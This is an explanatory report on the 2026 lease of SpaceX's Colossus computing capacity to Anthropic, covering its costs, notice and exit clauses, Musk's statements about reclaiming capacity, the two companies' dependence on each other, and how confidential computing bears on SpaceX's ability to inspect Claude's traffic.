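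SpaceX described the terms in its IPO filing on May 20, 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, and either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the final version, in June, put the total at about 325,000 GPUs and allowed notice only after the first three months.

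In late May, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the lease as shorter, at 180 days with a 90-day right to cancel on both sides. He wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. His 180-day figure fits the June filing if he was adding the 90 days' notice to the first three months.

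SpaceX had a legal reason to emphasize how easily the deal could end. US securities rules can require a company to publish a contract that its business substantially depends on. When regulators asked about the Anthropic agreements, SpaceX replied that it could easily give the GPUs to other customers or use them for its own models. It also pointed to the 90-day exit clause. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX said it had negotiated the clause partly for this flexibility.

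When the companies announced the lease, Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX had kept the right to take its computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release didn't mention this condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract does. Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, adds that Musk gave no threshold for harm, so he alone might decide what counts. If the condition is in the contract, it could let SpaceX take the computing power back without waiting 90 days. Otherwise, SpaceX could still turn off the machines, but Anthropic could presumably sue for breach of contract.

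Musk has since been more reassuring. In July, an X user pointed out that he could ruin Anthropic whenever he liked, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026). 中财网's *马斯克力赞Anthropic AI领先 承诺不中断巨额算力供应* (2026) reports that Musk replied that badly hurting a competitor by cutting off its service wasn't his style. This is a weak guarantee because it was only a post on X, and he had called Anthropic "evil" a few months earlier.

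### How the lease stands now

The companies have since made the deal larger and harder to leave. According to its October filing, Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing power by some point in 2029, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the earliest exits are in early April and late May.

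SpaceX now depends on Anthropic as well. Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government did (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). Cutting Anthropic off would cost SpaceX this income until it found other customers. It could also worry Google, which rents from SpaceX.

This protects Anthropic less when GPUs are scarce, because SpaceX can then replace Anthropic more easily than Anthropic can replace SpaceX. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could use the 90-day clause to cancel the deal and offer it again at two or three times the price, and that Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. At the December rate, that would be $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month. Musk replied that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, whose income would fall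 if computing power became plentiful and cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). SpaceX seems more likely to demand a higher price than to shut down the workload suddenly, because a price increase would let it keep its largest customer without breaking the contract.

Days later, reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027. Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). By November 22, he was saying that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026). That would be about six times all the capacity SpaceX had running at the end of September.

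Anthropic has other suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, of which the SpaceX deal is about 15 percent. But some of that money is probably for data centers that don't exist yet, so SpaceX's share of the GPUs Anthropic can use today may be much higher. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Anthropic could easily move the weights within ninety days, but it probably couldn't replace 325,000 GPUs in that time.

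Anthropic doesn't appear to have said where it uses GPU-CC, so it isn't safe to assume that the feature protects the copies of Claude at Colossus. The H100s and H200s there may be able to use it, but the GB200s probably couldn't when the lease began, because NVIDIA was still extending it to Grace Blackwell racks in October.

If GPU-CC is on, it would complicate Musk's condition about harm to humanity. SpaceX couldn't read Claude's conversations to look for harm, so it would have to rely on news reports, complaints or Anthropic's disclosures. If it decided that one customer was using Claude to do serious harm, it couldn't block only that customer's requests without Anthropic's help. It would have to shut down servers that also serve other customers.
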